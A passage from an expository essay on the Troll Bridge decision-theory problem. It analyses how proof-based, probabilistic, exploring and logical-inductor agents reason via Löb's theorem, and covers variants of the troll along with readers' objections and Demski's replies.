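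The default matters only if the agent can reach it. Suppose we delete the fourth line, so that the agent never checks whether staying yields 0, and make "cross" the default. If PA is sound, none of the remaining searches succeeds. The agent crosses by default, the original troll does nothing, and the agent gets +10, though not for a good reason. This case needs the altered troll. We again assume □X and that the agent crosses. If it crossed on a proof, PA is inconsistent by the same steps as before. Otherwise, it crossed by default. The altered troll blows up the bridge in both cases. So □X → X, and PA proves X. When Demski suggested this troll, he said he had not checked the proof in detail, but it holds.

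With this change, crossing implies only that PA is inconsistent or the agent crossed by default. Demski accepted that he could then no longer accuse the agent of reasoning as if it controlled arithmetic. He still objected that the agent rejects an action because taking it would be a sign of the agent's own insanity, and that it relies on an argument that looks circular to do so.

Swapping the first two lines of the code, a much smaller change, does make the agent cross. The agent then looks for a proof that staying gives U = 10 before it looks for a proof that crossing does. An inconsistent PA proves everything, so the swapped agent would *stay* if PA were inconsistent. PA can therefore prove "if A crosses, U = 10" without Löb's theorem. If the agent crosses, its search for a proof of "if A stays, U = 10" must have failed. So there is a statement that PA does not prove, which means that PA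 is consistent, the bridge holds and U = 10.

The swapped agent acts on that proof unless it first finds a proof that staying yields 10. Staying actually yields 0, so PA could use such a proof to show that the agent crosses. But the agent's code would make it stay once it found the proof, and PA could verify that too. If PA is consistent, no such proof exists, so the swapped agent crosses and gets +10.

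In the exchange with Stuart, Demski considered programs whose order of actions is left open, and thought they would still refuse to cross. His argument goes from "PA proves that PA proves that staying yields 10" to "PA proves that staying yields 10", a step PA does not allow. Without it, the argument shows only that if □X holds and the agent crosses, then PA proves its own inconsistency (□□⊥). This is weaker than □⊥ and does not set off the original troll.

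Demski was right that a slightly different troll, fitted to the agent, brings the refusal back and rescues the example. This troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA proves □⊥. A logic that proves itself inconsistent either is inconsistent or has proved a falsehood, so it is unsound, and *Troll Bridge* gives unsound logic as its example of a dumb reason for crossing. With this troll, assuming that PA proves X and that the swapped agent crosses leads to □□⊥ and hence to U = −10. This establishes □X → X, so Löb's theorem gives X, and the swapped agent stays if PA is sound. Stuart was also right to suspect that the result depends on details of the program, though the detail that matters is the order of the searches.

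Giving the agent a stronger logic helps only if the troll keeps testing the weaker one. Suppose the agent searches for proofs in PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. If the troll still tests PA, the agent immediately proves that crossing yields 10, and crosses. But the troll is meant to test the logic the agent uses. If it tests the stronger system, the derivation applies again with "provable in the stronger system" in place of "provable in PA". The agent also can't solve the problem by using a system with an axiom asserting that system's own consistency, because any such system is inconsistent by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

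A real program also has to stop searching at some point. One reader argued that this blocks the proof, because if "provable" means "found by the agent's search", then only finitely many statements are provable, such a system cannot contain PA, and Löb's theorem does not apply to it. Demski replied that a prover with limited resources can still prove a form of Löb's theorem about itself, although the argument needs further assumptions, because a limited search may miss the proof that matters. For details he cited Critch (2016), *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. Critch starts from the fact that Löb's and Gödel's theorems concern systems with unlimited resources for writing and checking proofs, while any real system that reasons about itself has limited memory and speed. A limit on the search therefore protects an agent only if the search happens to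 stop before it finds the Löbian proof.

### Is the refusal sane?

The first comment under *Troll Bridge* defended the agent by arguing from its point of view. If I cross, I must have proved that crossing is a good idea, which means I have proved that I am consistent. Then I am inconsistent, and the bridge blows up. So I should not cross.

When this argument is made exact, it is the same as the one for Eisenstat's 2015 agent, and it gives a second proof of X that does not assume □X. (The agent here could also cross because of a proof that crossing gives U = 0, but then PA proves that A does not cross, so it also proves "if A crosses, U = 10".) PA is strong enough to reason about itself in this way. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* points out that the much weaker arithmetic Q cannot prove the conditional that Gödel's argument relies on.

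The refusal to cross can look like ordinary caution, because the agent acts only on proofs, the safety of the bridge depends on the consistency of the agent's logic, and the agent cannot prove that its logic is consistent. Another reader compared it with an agent that acts only when it is certain that its logic is consistent. That agent would never do anything, because such certainty does not exist, but it would not be making a mistake.

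Demski agreed that the short version describes the argument accurately. He thought the reasoning was neither obviously pathological nor obviously sane. An agent that cannot tell whether its logic is consistent ought to be uncertain what would happen on the bridge, but this one is certain of disaster. It also reasons as if its choice settled whether PA is consistent.

Like the original agent, the swapped agent cannot prove that its logic is consistent. It crosses anyway, because it needs to prove only that its logic is consistent *if it crosses*. So the inability to prove consistency does not by itself explain why the original agent refuses. The original refuses because its code would make it cross if its logic were inconsistent, and the swapped agent crosses because its code would make it stay in that case. Both agents rely on a proof in PA that uses the agent's action to draw a conclusion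 about whether arithmetic is consistent, and whether this favours crossing or staying depends on the program. This supports Demski's suspicion of the inference, whatever one thinks of the decision.

#### Whether the agent "controls" arithmetic

Several readers objected to the word "control". One described a man who jumps off a roof if and only if he can (falsely) prove that jumping is wise, and asked whether he chooses whether he is insane by choosing whether to jump. The jump only reveals the insanity that explains it. Another reader made the same point about the bridge, arguing that the consistency of the agent's logic controls its behaviour, not the reverse.

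Demski agreed, and said that this was his complaint. The agent checks whether an action implies a result and chooses accordingly, so it treats the implication as if it were a causal link, though Demski did not claim that it has any opinion about causes. Causal decision theorists similarly criticize evidential decision theorists for acting as if correlation were causation, and that criticism can apply even if evidential decision theorists reject the description.

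Demski compares the case with the Smoking Lesion, a standard objection to evidential decision theory. In that story, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke. An agent that judges actions by what they would reveal refuses to smoke because smoking would be evidence of the lesion, even though refusing doesn't remove it. In Troll Bridge, an inconsistent logic corresponds to the lesion, crossing to smoking, and the explosion to cancer. Demski thinks the cases are alike because both kinds of agent evaluate an action as they would an observation, by adding it to what they know and looking at the world that results. He is generally dissatisfied with how the Smoking Lesion is set up and now regards Troll Bridge as the better version of it.

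He has nonetheless defended evidential decision theory against many criticisms of this type. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, he argues that an agent's expectations about what an action would lead to should equal its expectations conditional on taking the action, because otherwise somebody can offer it a set of bets on which it is sure to lose. In the same post, he still calls Troll Bridge "real and concerning".

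One reader tried to defend the agent by accepting that it can control whether PA is consistent, and argued that anything else can too. If a rolling ball both stopped and kept rolling, PA would be inconsistent. He said people dismiss this as impossible only because they assume consistency, which an agent that reasons in PA is not entitled to do. Demski answered that this confuses two statements. PA proves, for any statement, that it is not both true and false, so the agent is certain that the ball will not do both. But PA cannot prove ¬□⊥, the much more complicated statement that PA proves no contradiction. The agent is therefore sure that the world is consistent and unsure only about PA. The reader replied that an agent with no system beyond PA to think in may be unable to distinguish the two, since if PA is inconsistent, the agent believes every statement and its negation.

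The troll's trigger is □⊥, so the ball argument does not help the agent at the bridge.

#### The observer and the chooser

One reader in the discussion usefully distinguished how an observer should use the theorem X from how the agent should. An observer who knows the agent's code and sees it step onto the bridge should conclude that the agent's logic is inconsistent and expect an explosion. The observer is right to rely on PA's theorem, since this agent crosses only if PA is inconsistent. But while the agent is still deciding, it should consider only what its action would cause, not what the action would reveal about its reasons. The reader meant this as a disagreement with Demski, who replied that it was the problem he had in mind.

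Demski illustrates the difference with chess. A player sees that moving the queen into danger forces checkmate in four moves. A spectator who has not seen the mate may well take the move as a sign of a weak player and expect the attack to fail. It would be strange for the player to reason the same way and reject the move because only weak players move the queen into danger, and weak players bungle a mate in four. Demski conceded that a player with independent evidence of playing badly that day is right to expect more mistakes and to avoid moves that need precise follow-up. His objection applies only when the player's sole reason for calling the move bad is that they expect to play badly after it.

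What the chooser should use in place of X is less clear. One proposal in the discussion was to give logic an ordering that records which statements cause which, and to let the agent accept only proofs in which its action causes the utility. Eisenstat's diagnosis of his own example already suggests this ban on reasoning backward from an action to its causes. The proposer looked for cases in which the ban would rule out something sensible. Suppose the bridge is safe if and only if PA proves that it is safe. An agent might argue that if it crosses, it must have proved the bridge safe, so the bridge is safe and it should cross. This backward reasoning reaches the right conclusion, but the agent does not need it. "The bridge is safe" follows from its own provability, so by Löb's theorem PA proves it without mentioning the agent.

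He then tried a bridge that is safe if and only if the agent decides to cross. The agent's choice now appears in the condition, and crossing looks like the right answer. The reply was that this equivalence is not enough to justify crossing. Suppose the bridge is unsafe for an unrelated reason and the agent is not going to cross. Then "the bridge is safe" and "the agent crosses" are both false, so the equivalence is true, but staying is still correct. Whether the agent should rely on the equivalence depends on why it holds, which PA's "if" does not express.

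Demski agrees with the agent's defenders that it makes sense for an agent which acts only on proofs not to cross a bridge whose safety depends on the consistency of its own logic. He faults only the reasoning by which it reaches that decision. Stuart questioned even that criticism, asking how anyone can call the agent's counterfactual reasoning crazy when Löb's theorem guarantees that a proof of X exists but does not show what the proof looks like. Demski answered that this agent has no counterfactuals apart from its theorems. It uses "PA proves that crossing implies −10" as its account of what crossing would lead to, whatever the proof is.

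Defenders of proof-based decision theory have told him that it makes perfect sense for the agent to treat the consistency of PA as depending on its action, and that the problem is therefore unfair. He thinks that whether Troll Bridge counts against agents that decide by proof depends almost entirely on whether it is unreasonable to treat consistency this way. He has also said that he could imagine coming to agree with the defenders about this agent, since it has no way to take a calculated risk.

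## An agent that weighs probabilities

The agent that acts only on proofs stays off the bridge because it cannot take a calculated risk. An agent that maximises expected utility can take one, and several readers of *Troll Bridge* thought that this would remove the problem. One of them wrote that if an agent is confident but not certain that its logic is consistent, crossing has a positive expected utility, and crossing for that reason does not imply that its logic is inconsistent. He added that surviving would give the agent useful outside evidence of its consistency. Another objection was that a step in the argument would fail, because the proof-based agent crosses only if PA has proved something good about crossing, whereas an agent that gives +10 a 99% chance needs no such proof.

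Demski responded by adding a second version of the problem to the post. The agent in this version weighs probabilities and still refuses to cross, which he thinks looks like an outright mistake.

### The agent and its troll

The agent has a probability distribution P over statements. P respects logic, and for now it does so perfectly: it takes account of every theorem of PA, however long the proof. The agent's code is:

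1. If P(cross) = 0, cross.
2. Otherwise, if P(stay) = 0, stay.
3. Otherwise, take the action with the higher expected utility, conditional on taking it. On a tie, stay.

The third line is evidential decision theory. The first two are the chicken rule written in terms of probabilities, and they cover the cases where the third line would divide by zero.

The troll blows up the bridge if and only if the agent crosses because of line 1. That line makes the agent cross because it was certain it would not, which is a dumb reason to cross. This trigger is close to the old one. Suppose P gives a positive probability to everything that PA does not refute. Then line 1 applies only if PA proves that the agent does not cross. But then the agent does cross, and PA can verify this from the code, so PA is inconsistent. Conversely, if PA is inconsistent, it refutes everything, including the statement that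 the agent crosses, so line 1 applies.

### The refusal

Let X again be "if A crosses, U = −10". As with the proof-based agent, we want to show inside PA that □X → X, and then apply Löb's theorem. Only the middle of the derivation differs. Assume □X, and assume that A crosses.

- By □X, PA refutes "A crosses and U is not −10", so P gives that statement probability 0. If P(cross) is above 0, crossing therefore has an expected utility of exactly −10.
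- PA proves that staying gives U = 0, so staying has an expected utility of 0. Line 3 would have made A stay, and line 2 never makes it cross.
- So A crossed because of line 1, the troll blew up the bridge, and U = −10.

PA therefore proves □X → X, and by Löb's theorem it proves X. The agent gives X probability 1, so it expects −10 from crossing and 0 from staying, and it stays. If PA is consistent, line 1 never applies, and an agent that crossed because it judged the odds favorable would have got +10.

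The derivation has to cover the possibility that PA is inconsistent, because PA cannot rule it out. An inconsistent PA both proves and refutes every statement, so no P can fully "respect logic" by giving 1 to everything proved and 0 to everything refuted. Demski notes in the discussion that one then has to choose between these two requirements. The derivation needs only the second. Under that requirement, if PA is inconsistent, then P(cross) is 0, so the agent crosses by line 1 and X is true.

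Although swapping the first two searches got the proof-based agent across, swapping lines 1 and 2 does not help here, because the troll now reacts to the clause itself. Given □X, line 3 still rules out crossing, so only P(cross) = 0 could make the agent cross.

### What the refusal costs

Suppose an agent gains 10 by crossing safely, loses d if it is blown up, and gives probability p to an explosion if it crosses. Crossing then has an expected value of 10(1 − p) − dp, which is positive when p is below 10/(10 + d). With d = 10, the agent should cross if p is below 0.5. With d = 0.000001, it should cross if p is below about 0.9999999, and even an agent that thinks an explosion 99% likely expects to gain about 0.1 by crossing.

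The agent with the three-line code refuses in both cases. The derivation uses the payoffs only to show that being blown up is worse than staying, so it works for every positive d. Demski argued that excessive caution can't explain the refusal, because the agent also refuses when the worst case is barely worse than staying at home. This was a reply to a reader who had suggested that the agent was guarding too heavily against the worst case.

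The agent's prior makes no difference either. Let q be the agent's probability that PA is inconsistent, say one in a million. If P gives a positive probability to everything unrefuted, q cannot be 0, because PA never refutes its own inconsistency. Because PA proves X, it also proves that this agent crosses if and only if PA is inconsistent. The two statements are therefore true in exactly the same cases, so P(cross) is also q. Conditional on crossing, the probability that PA is inconsistent is q/q = 1.

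The agent is therefore 99.9999% sure that PA is consistent and completely sure that crossing would end in an explosion. A smaller q would not make it less sure of the explosion, since q cancels out. If it used q itself as the chance of an explosion, crossing would be worth 10 − 20q, or 9.99998.

Demski criticised the proof-based agent's reasoning but not its decision. He criticises both in the agent that weighs probabilities. He thinks this agent should have some doubt about whether it would be crossing for a good reason, because it cannot know that its logic is consistent, but that it should be able to weigh that doubt against the reward. Some choice of payoffs that keeps the three outcomes in the same order should therefore make the risk worth taking, yet the agent refuses to cross under any such choice.

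#### The other tie-break

Under line 3, the agent stays if there is a tie. Demski grants that this is arbitrary and considers an agent that crosses on a tie instead. For that agent, he changes the troll so that it also blows up the bridge if there was a tie, and says that the proof then works in the same way.

It does, but the original troll would have been enough. Given □X, crossing is worth −10 and staying is worth 0, so there is no tie to break. The tie-break could matter only if an explosion were also worth 0. An agent that crosses on a tie would then cross even if it were certain of the explosion, but it would lose nothing by crossing.

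### The Smoking Lesion and evidential decision theory

Demski used the resemblance between Troll Bridge and the Smoking Lesion to argue that deciding by proof is essentially a form of evidential decision theory. He also warned readers not to be convinced until they had seen a real evidential agent fail on Troll Bridge. The agent with the three-line code is an evidential agent, apart from the chicken rule.

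Suppose PA proves "if A does a, then U = u". An evidential agent that respects logic and assigns positive probability to a must then value a at exactly u. So whenever PA proves a single utility for every action, proof-based and evidential agents rank the actions identically. They differ when PA proves nothing about an action. The proof-based agent then has no value for it, but the evidential agent still has an estimate. That estimate does not help the evidential agent at the bridge, because Löb's theorem supplies a proof about the utility of crossing, and the proof overrides the estimate.

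A causal decision theorist says that in both stories the agent should keep the probability of the defect, whether a lesion or an inconsistent logic, fixed while it compares its actions. If that probability is q, the expected value of crossing the bridge is 10 − 20q.

In the Smoking Lesion, the correlation between smoking and cancer is given in the problem and holds before the agent starts to deliberate, whereas at the bridge the agent's own policy produces the correlation. Crossing is a sure sign that PA is inconsistent only because the agent refuses to cross in every other case. If line 3 made it cross, its crossing would be almost no evidence about whether PA is consistent.

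This may be why Demski treats the bridge as a harder case than his chess example. He says his defences of evidential decision theory work against the chess example but fail against Troll Bridge. He presents the causal criticism because he thinks anyone who takes Troll Bridge seriously has to face it, but he does not endorse it as an argument for causal decision theory.

### Is the reasoning circular?

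Demski drew a general rule from his example of the chess player who rejects a winning queen move because only bad players make such moves. A player has to work out what a move leads to, without assuming insanity, before calling the move insane. Otherwise the reasoning might be circular, with the player avoiding the move only because it looks insane and the move looking insane only because the player avoids it.

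A reader who thought the agent's reasoning was sane asked for a chess-like game in which that reasoning would do any harm. Demski suggested making the troll the opponent and the bridge a strategy, with the players' source code visible, but admitted that this was just the Troll Bridge problem recast as chess. He had hoped that in a game with several moves, a dumb player could lose more naturally, through its own later mistakes.

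The reader then built a case in which a move does reveal that the next moves will be bad. Three subroutines vote on each move in a chess game, and nobody knows how much weight each has. Timmy likes moving big pieces, Johnny plays good chess, and Spike tries to win given what the other two are like. Of the three possible moves, A and B lead to a gambit that Johnny would play well and Timmy would ruin. Johnny thinks that playing alone he would win 80% of the time after A or B and 75% after C, so he votes for A and B. Timmy gives C a full vote, B a fifth of a vote and A nothing.

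Spike wants the gambit only if he and Johnny can outvote Timmy on later moves. He should therefore support A and oppose B, even though both lead to the same gambit. If Spike puts all his weight on A, B can win only if a fifth of Timmy's weight is more than all of Spike's. So a win for B shows that Timmy is powerful and likely to ruin the later moves. Spike is right to judge a move partly by what it would reveal about the player who makes it.

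Demski conceded that it makes perfect sense to expect bad moves after a bad-looking one, and that this inference is not an example of whatever mistake the agent makes at the bridge. He also conceded that if the two inferences were as alike as he had been suggesting, the agent's reasoning would be sensible too.

Demski kept only his objection to a player who calls a move bad solely because they expect to play badly after it. Spike has an independent reason to distrust B, which is how Timmy votes. A player with no such reason would be arguing in a circle. Demski had no natural example of anyone reasoning this way, and he left open whether the proof-based agent does. But the agent that weighs probabilities can take a calculated risk, and he called its reasoning "absolutely circular".

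Comparing two possible beliefs shows the circularity. Suppose the agent could disregard X and believed that crossing had a 99% chance of giving U = 10. Line 3 would make it cross, the troll would do nothing, and the agent's confidence would be justified. If the agent were instead certain that crossing would give U = −10, only line 1 could make it cross, so that belief would also be correct. Each belief helps make itself true, but the agent's U is 10 higher with the first.

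However, Löb's theorem applies only to the gloomy belief. PA can prove that a proof of the gloomy belief would make it true, which is all the theorem requires. To prove the same about the hopeful belief, PA would have to assume its own consistency, which it cannot prove. It would need that assumption because an inconsistent PA would trigger line 1 and bring down the bridge.

So the derivation contains no fallacy, and X is true of this agent. Demski's criticism applies better to how the agent uses X. The only reason for pessimism that does not depend on the agent's own refusal is the small chance q that PA is inconsistent, and a one-in-a-million chance cannot justify certainty.

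### Agents with limited reasoning

No real agent can take account of every theorem of PA. Demski says the argument still applies to a limited agent, as long as it respects the proofs it finds and eventually finds the Löbian proof.

The reader who doubted that Löb's theorem applies to a limited search also considered keeping "provable in PA" as the meaning of □. The derivation then fails at a different step, because □X no longer guarantees that the agent values crossing at −10. A limited agent may not have found the proof, and may cross because its estimate is favourable. The reader could not fault Demski's logic for the omniscient agent, and thought it strange that a more limited agent should be safe from the troll. Demski agreed that □ has to mean "found by the agent's search", and relied on Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem.

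Löb's theorem itself does not apply when proof length has a fixed limit. Write □ₖX for "X has a proof of at most k symbols". There are finitely many such proofs, so PA can check them all. If one of them proves X, then PA proves X. If none does, PA proves that X has no proof that short. In both cases PA proves □ₖX → X. This holds for every X, including false ones, so if Löb's theorem held for □ₖ with a fixed k, PA would prove everything.

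Critch's theorem avoids this by using a family of statements X(k), one for each limit k. It requires a single proof that □ₖX(k) → X(k) for every k. Checking the short proofs one by one cannot provide this, because the check gets longer as k grows. If such a single proof exists, PA proves X(k) for every k above some threshold.

The theorem requires a proof system that can represent every computable function, write the number k in about log k symbols, and use abbreviations. If a statement has a proof of n symbols, the system must also be able to prove that such a proof exists, in some larger number of symbols E(n). The search limit must grow faster with k than E(n) does when n is about log k. Critch thought it reasonable to expect E(n) to be roughly proportional to n in real theorem provers, but gave only an informal estimate.

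Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, replace the estimate with a proof. They work in PA with two extra symbols for the actions in the Prisoner's Dilemma and prove, without relying on abbreviations, that E(n) grows no faster than a polynomial of degree 16. This is far worse than proportional growth, but it is enough because the argument applies E only to proofs whose length is some power of log k. For large k, even the 16th power of such a length is much smaller than k.

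Their theorem also shows that, above the threshold, X(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, which is the form of the conclusion that an agent with a limited search needs. The proof assistant Lean has checked the whole proof. Language models wrote most of the Lean code, and 96,000 of its roughly 159,000 lines prove the bound on E.

Both works use the theorem to show that programs cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so its premise has to be checked separately for the bridge. Let the agent Aₖ search all proofs of up to k symbols, and let X(k) be "if Aₖ crosses, U = −10". Suppose the search finds a proof of X(k), and k is large enough for it to also find the short proof that staying is worth 0. If Aₖ respects the proofs it finds, it values crossing at −10 and staying at 0, so only line 1 can make it cross, and then the troll blows up the bridge. The argument is the same for every such k, so PA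 can prove it for all of them together. Every agent of this kind above the threshold therefore finds the proof and does not cross.

There is no such guarantee below the threshold. An agent that starts out optimistic and cannot search far enough may cross and get +10. The reader was right that a limited agent can do better than an omniscient one, but it loses this advantage once it can reason well enough. Neither theorem gives the size of the threshold.

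All of this depends on treating a proof as conclusive. A comment under *Musings on Exploration*, a post on whether agents should have exploration built in, reports a remark by "Sam" (presumably Eisenstat) that Löb's theorem fails if □X means "X has a probability of at least 0.95". The comment gives no argument, but the claim is easy to check when the probability function P is computable. Suppose PA neither proves nor refutes a statement X, and P(X) = 0.5. Since P is computable, PA proves that P(X) is below 0.95. It therefore proves "if P(X) is at least 0.95, then X", because the "if" part is false. Löb's theorem would then imply that PA proves X, which it does not.

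The usual proof of the theorem also fails when high probability replaces provability. It relies on Y being provable whenever X → Y and X are both provable. If X → Y and X each have a probability of 0.95, Y is only guaranteed a probability of at least 0.90, and every further step can lower that bound. This could help only an agent that keeps some doubt about a statement even after finding a proof of it. The agent with the three-line code gives probability 1 to whatever PA proves, so it does not benefit.

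## An agent that reasons and also explores

The agent that weighs probabilities never crosses the bridge, so it never sees the bridge hold. An obvious remedy is to make it sometimes cross at random. If it got +10 a few times, it would have evidence against its own theorem.

Whether it would get +10 depends on what the troll counts as a dumb reason. In *Troll Bridge*, Demski takes this to mean any reason other than "crossing is a good idea", which includes crossing because a coin came up heads. So he lets the troll blow up the bridge on exploratory crossings too. This could look like a rule invented to defeat the remedy, but Demski argues that exploration is a close relative of the chicken rule. He links the two through a chain of four rules:

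1. Take an action if PA proves that you will not take it.
2. Take an action if you give it probability 0.
3. Take an action if you give it a probability below some small number ε.
4. Take an action at random with probability ε.

The first two are the chicken rules of the earlier agents, and they coincide for an agent that assigns probability 0 to whatever it can disprove and to nothing else. Raising the threshold from 0 to ε extends the same idea. The conditional expected utility of an action is undefined when the action has probability 0, and unreliable when the probability is slightly higher, because the agent has little experience of the action. *Musings on Exploration* points out that conditioning on an action divides any error in the underlying estimates by the action's probability. If the agent's probability for "I cross and get +10" is wrong by 0.001, and its probability of crossing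 is 0.01, its estimate of the chance of +10 given that it crosses is wrong by 0.1.

The last step only changes where the randomness comes from. An agent cannot predict itself if it does something else whenever it is too sure of its action, a rule that Demski and Garrabrant recommend as a good way to implement exploration. Epsilon-exploration instead gets its unpredictability from an outside source. The rules also have similar purposes, since the chicken rule keeps every action logically possible from the agent's point of view so that it can reason about each one, and exploration ensures that the agent's experience includes every action so that it can learn about each one.

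The chain gives a reason to treat the two kinds of crossing alike, but only exploration harms the agent in practice. If PA is consistent, the chicken rule never makes the agent do anything, and the troll in the earlier versions never has to act. A random explorer does walk onto the bridge, and the troll blows it up.

*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) does not use the chain. Its troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses without believing that crossing has a positive expected value, so the condition directly covers exploratory crossings. A safe crossing is worth +1, and an explosion can be worth any negative amount. The agent again refuses to cross, whatever its prior.

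### The repeated game

Demski's exploring agent plays the game repeatedly and learns from the results. In each round, it explores with a small probability ε by tossing a fair coin to decide whether to cross. Otherwise, it runs the three-line code of the agent that weighs probabilities, except that it breaks ties at random.

The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses while exploring, or if it crosses and PA is inconsistent.

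Exploration changes one step of the derivation. Let X be "if A crosses in this round, U = −10", and assume □X. The agent then values crossing at −10 and staying at 0, so expected utility gives it no reason to cross. If it crosses anyway, either P(cross) was 0, which again means that PA is inconsistent, or the agent was exploring. The troll blows up the bridge in either case, so PA still proves □X → X, and Löb's theorem still gives X.

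Suppose the agent explores in 10% of rounds, tossing a coin to decide whether to cross. It then crosses by coin toss in 5% of all rounds and loses 10 each time, an average loss of 0.5 a round. If it also crosses in the other 90% of rounds, it gains 10 each time, which brings its overall average to +8.5 a round. If it has accepted the proof, it stays put in those rounds and averages −0.5, slightly worse than the 0 it would get by never exploring and never crossing.

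Experience does not correct it either. In a hundred typical rounds, an agent that crosses whenever it is free to choose makes 95 crossings, of which 5 end in an explosion, and its average crossing is worth about +8.9. An agent that has accepted the proof makes only 5 crossings, all exploratory, and all 5 end in an explosion, so its record agrees with what it proved. For a learner that does no logical reasoning, the outcome would depend on which of these habits it started with, but the agent here ends up refusing wherever it starts, because the proof does not depend on its prior.

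*Musings on Exploration* objects that the set-up is unfair to agents that explore. A learner finds out what causes what by trying actions at random, much as scientists do with randomised trials, and nobody should expect good results in an environment that punishes this. Even a person might learn to avoid a bridge that blew up whenever they thought "I feel like doing something unusual and seeing what happens". This is a good defence of the agent in the 5% of rounds in which it gets blown up. It is a weaker defence in the 90% of rounds in which the agent is not exploring and stays at home because of a proof, even though the troll would leave it alone.

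Demski worked this out for an agent that accounts for every theorem of PA, and again claims that the argument carries over to more limited agents. But he admits that this approach treats a proof as another observation for a Bayesian to update on, which is known to be a poor way to handle uncertainty about mathematics. So he turns to logical inductors, which were designed for that uncertainty.

### Deciding with a logical inductor

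In a logical inductor's market, a share in a mathematical statement pays 1 if the statement is true, so its price can serve as a probability. On day n, an agent uses that day's prices to calculate the expected utility conditional on each action, then takes the action with the highest expected utility. The next day, a new agent with a little more computing time faces a new problem of the same form. The market learns what an action leads to from what happened when earlier, simpler agents took it.

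*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* shows why such an agent needs to explore. In the five-and-ten problem, one trader might start with most of the money and bet that if the agent takes the $10, the utility will be 0. This conditional bet is void if the agent doesn't take the $10. The other traders have too little money to move the price much, so the agent takes the $5, and the trader gets its money back and can make the same bet the next day. The trader never loses money on this false bet, which is the market's counterpart of a spurious proof.

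One reader suggested topping up the market so that it always gives every action at least a small probability. The reply was that the trader loses money only if the agent takes the $10, and raising the probability of that action does not make the agent take it. With epsilon-exploration, the agent does sometimes take the $10, so the trader loses its bets and the agent learns to take the $10 in all but a small share of rounds.

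The post also identifies the weakness that the troll exploits. An exploring agent may take an action because it looks best or because the exploration step fired, and the results can differ. Suppose the agent gets a small reward for taking the $10 and a much larger one if a predictor expects it to take the $5. The predictor has only the agent's information, so it cannot foresee exploration. When the agent explores, the prediction is therefore the same whichever bill it takes, and taking the $10 always earns more. The agent learns to take the $10 nearly every time, and it loses the larger reward because the predictor learns to expect this. The results differ even more at the bridge, because the troll strikes exactly when the exploration step is active.

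### The claim that the agent eventually stops

Demski says in *Troll Bridge* that a logical inductor agent with exploration, facing a long sequence of bridges, will eventually notice the Löbian proof and refuse to cross. He finds this case even more frustrating than the others because the agent may first cross for a long time, reliably collecting +10 and apparently learning that the bridge is safe.

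Demski does not prove this claim in the post. He writes that the case is more complicated than the Bayesian one and that he is omitting the proof. When a reader argued that a logical inductor could cross, Demski said he would try to add the argument that the inductor eventually fails. Another reader asked for a link to that argument, and Demski pointed to the post's expanded discussion of uncertainty, which contains only hints for this case.

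He had published a sketch earlier, in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), and warned that he had not checked it in detail. He credits the ideas mainly to "Sam". The agent in the sketch uses an early state of the market to choose a policy rather than a single action, but this hardly affects the reasoning. Crossing safely is worth 10, staying is worth 5, and being blown up is worth 0. Let X(n) be the statement "if the agent crosses in round n, U = 0".

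- Suppose the market has received a proof of X(n) by the time the agent relies on it in round n, and suppose the agent crosses.
- If n is large enough, the market's prices fit the proof closely, so crossing looks worse than staying. The agent therefore did not choose to cross.
- So it was exploring, the troll blew up the bridge, and U = 0.
- For every large enough n, X(n) thus follows from its own provability. The agent can work this out, and Demski applies Löb's theorem to conclude that X(n) holds.

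The conclusion covers only "large enough" round numbers, so it is not contradicted if the agent crosses safely for years before it stops. After the agent stops, the only new crossings in its record are exploratory ones.

The argument depends mostly on the second step, which requires a proof to change the market's prices enough to alter what the agent does. This step held by definition for the agent with the three-line code, because that agent gave probability 1 to every theorem. But a market's prices come from its traders, and some of them may be betting against the proof's conclusion.

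### A rich trader that bets on crossing

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the paper on FairBot, raised this doubt in the discussion under *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*. He said he did not believe the argument, though he had not thought it through carefully. He wanted more care about "sufficiently large" and about the use of Löb's theorem. As a test case, he proposed a trader that starts with 90% of the market's wealth and "really wants to cross the bridge", and asked what happens when it tries.

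Demski's answer applied to a variant of logical induction in which a statement's price jumps to 1 as soon as a proof is found. In that variant, a proof that crossing is bad would immediately bankrupt the rich trader, and the argument would work. He would be surprised if the ordinary kind of inductor, which comes to believe proved statements quickly but not immediately, behaved very differently. But he could see how the difference might block the proof, and he agreed that somebody should check.

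*Passing Troll Bridge*, a post from February 2018, addresses Christiano's question and works through the details of the market. It uses payoffs of 1 for crossing, 0.5 for staying and 0 for an explosion. It finds that the variant with jumping prices "probably converges to failure", as Demski had said. The ordinary inductor also appears able to fail, because of an unexpected gap in its rules.

An inductor gives every trader a budget and scales down the trader's bets if they could lose more than that in any outcome that the proofs so far leave open. Once there is a proof of X, no open outcome makes X false, so buying shares in X is free of risk and the limit no longer applies. A trader with almost no money can wait for the proof and then order the largest number of shares it can name. Its order outweighs all the others, including the rich trader's, and pushes the price of X close to 1. Christiano's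 trader therefore can't use its initial wealth to hold the price down once there is a proof. A proof that crossing is bad would make the agent stay, as the Löbian argument requires.

This supports Demski's claim but does not establish it. Demski says that the agent *will* stop crossing, whereas *Passing Troll Bridge* shows at most how it could. Its author also strongly suspected that the order in which proofs reach the market can lead an inductor to take either bill in the five-and-ten problem. If so, the order of proofs may also affect what an inductor does at the bridge.

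#### Capping the bets

The same post then changes the market so that the rich trader can win. It limits how many shares each trader can move at a time, in proportion to the money that trader could still lose. The limit applies even to bets on proved statements, so a poor trader can no longer outweigh a rich one.

The author adds a trader called the enforcer, which starts with a large fortune. It buys whenever the price of "crossing pays off", conditional on crossing, falls below 0.51, and it would spend its whole fortune to keep that price from dropping below 0.505. Staying is worth 0.5, so as long as the enforcer has money, crossing looks slightly better and the agent crosses.

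To stop the enforcer, the other traders would have to sell it shares at about half of what those shares usually turn out to be worth, because the agent does cross and the bridge holds except when the agent is exploring. If the agent explores in 10% of rounds, a share bought at 0.51 gains 0.49 in the 90% of rounds without exploration, loses 0.51 in the 5% when the agent explores by crossing, and is void in the 5% when it explores by staying. The enforcer therefore makes an average profit of about 0.42 per share per round by defending the price, and the traders who sell to it lose the same amount.

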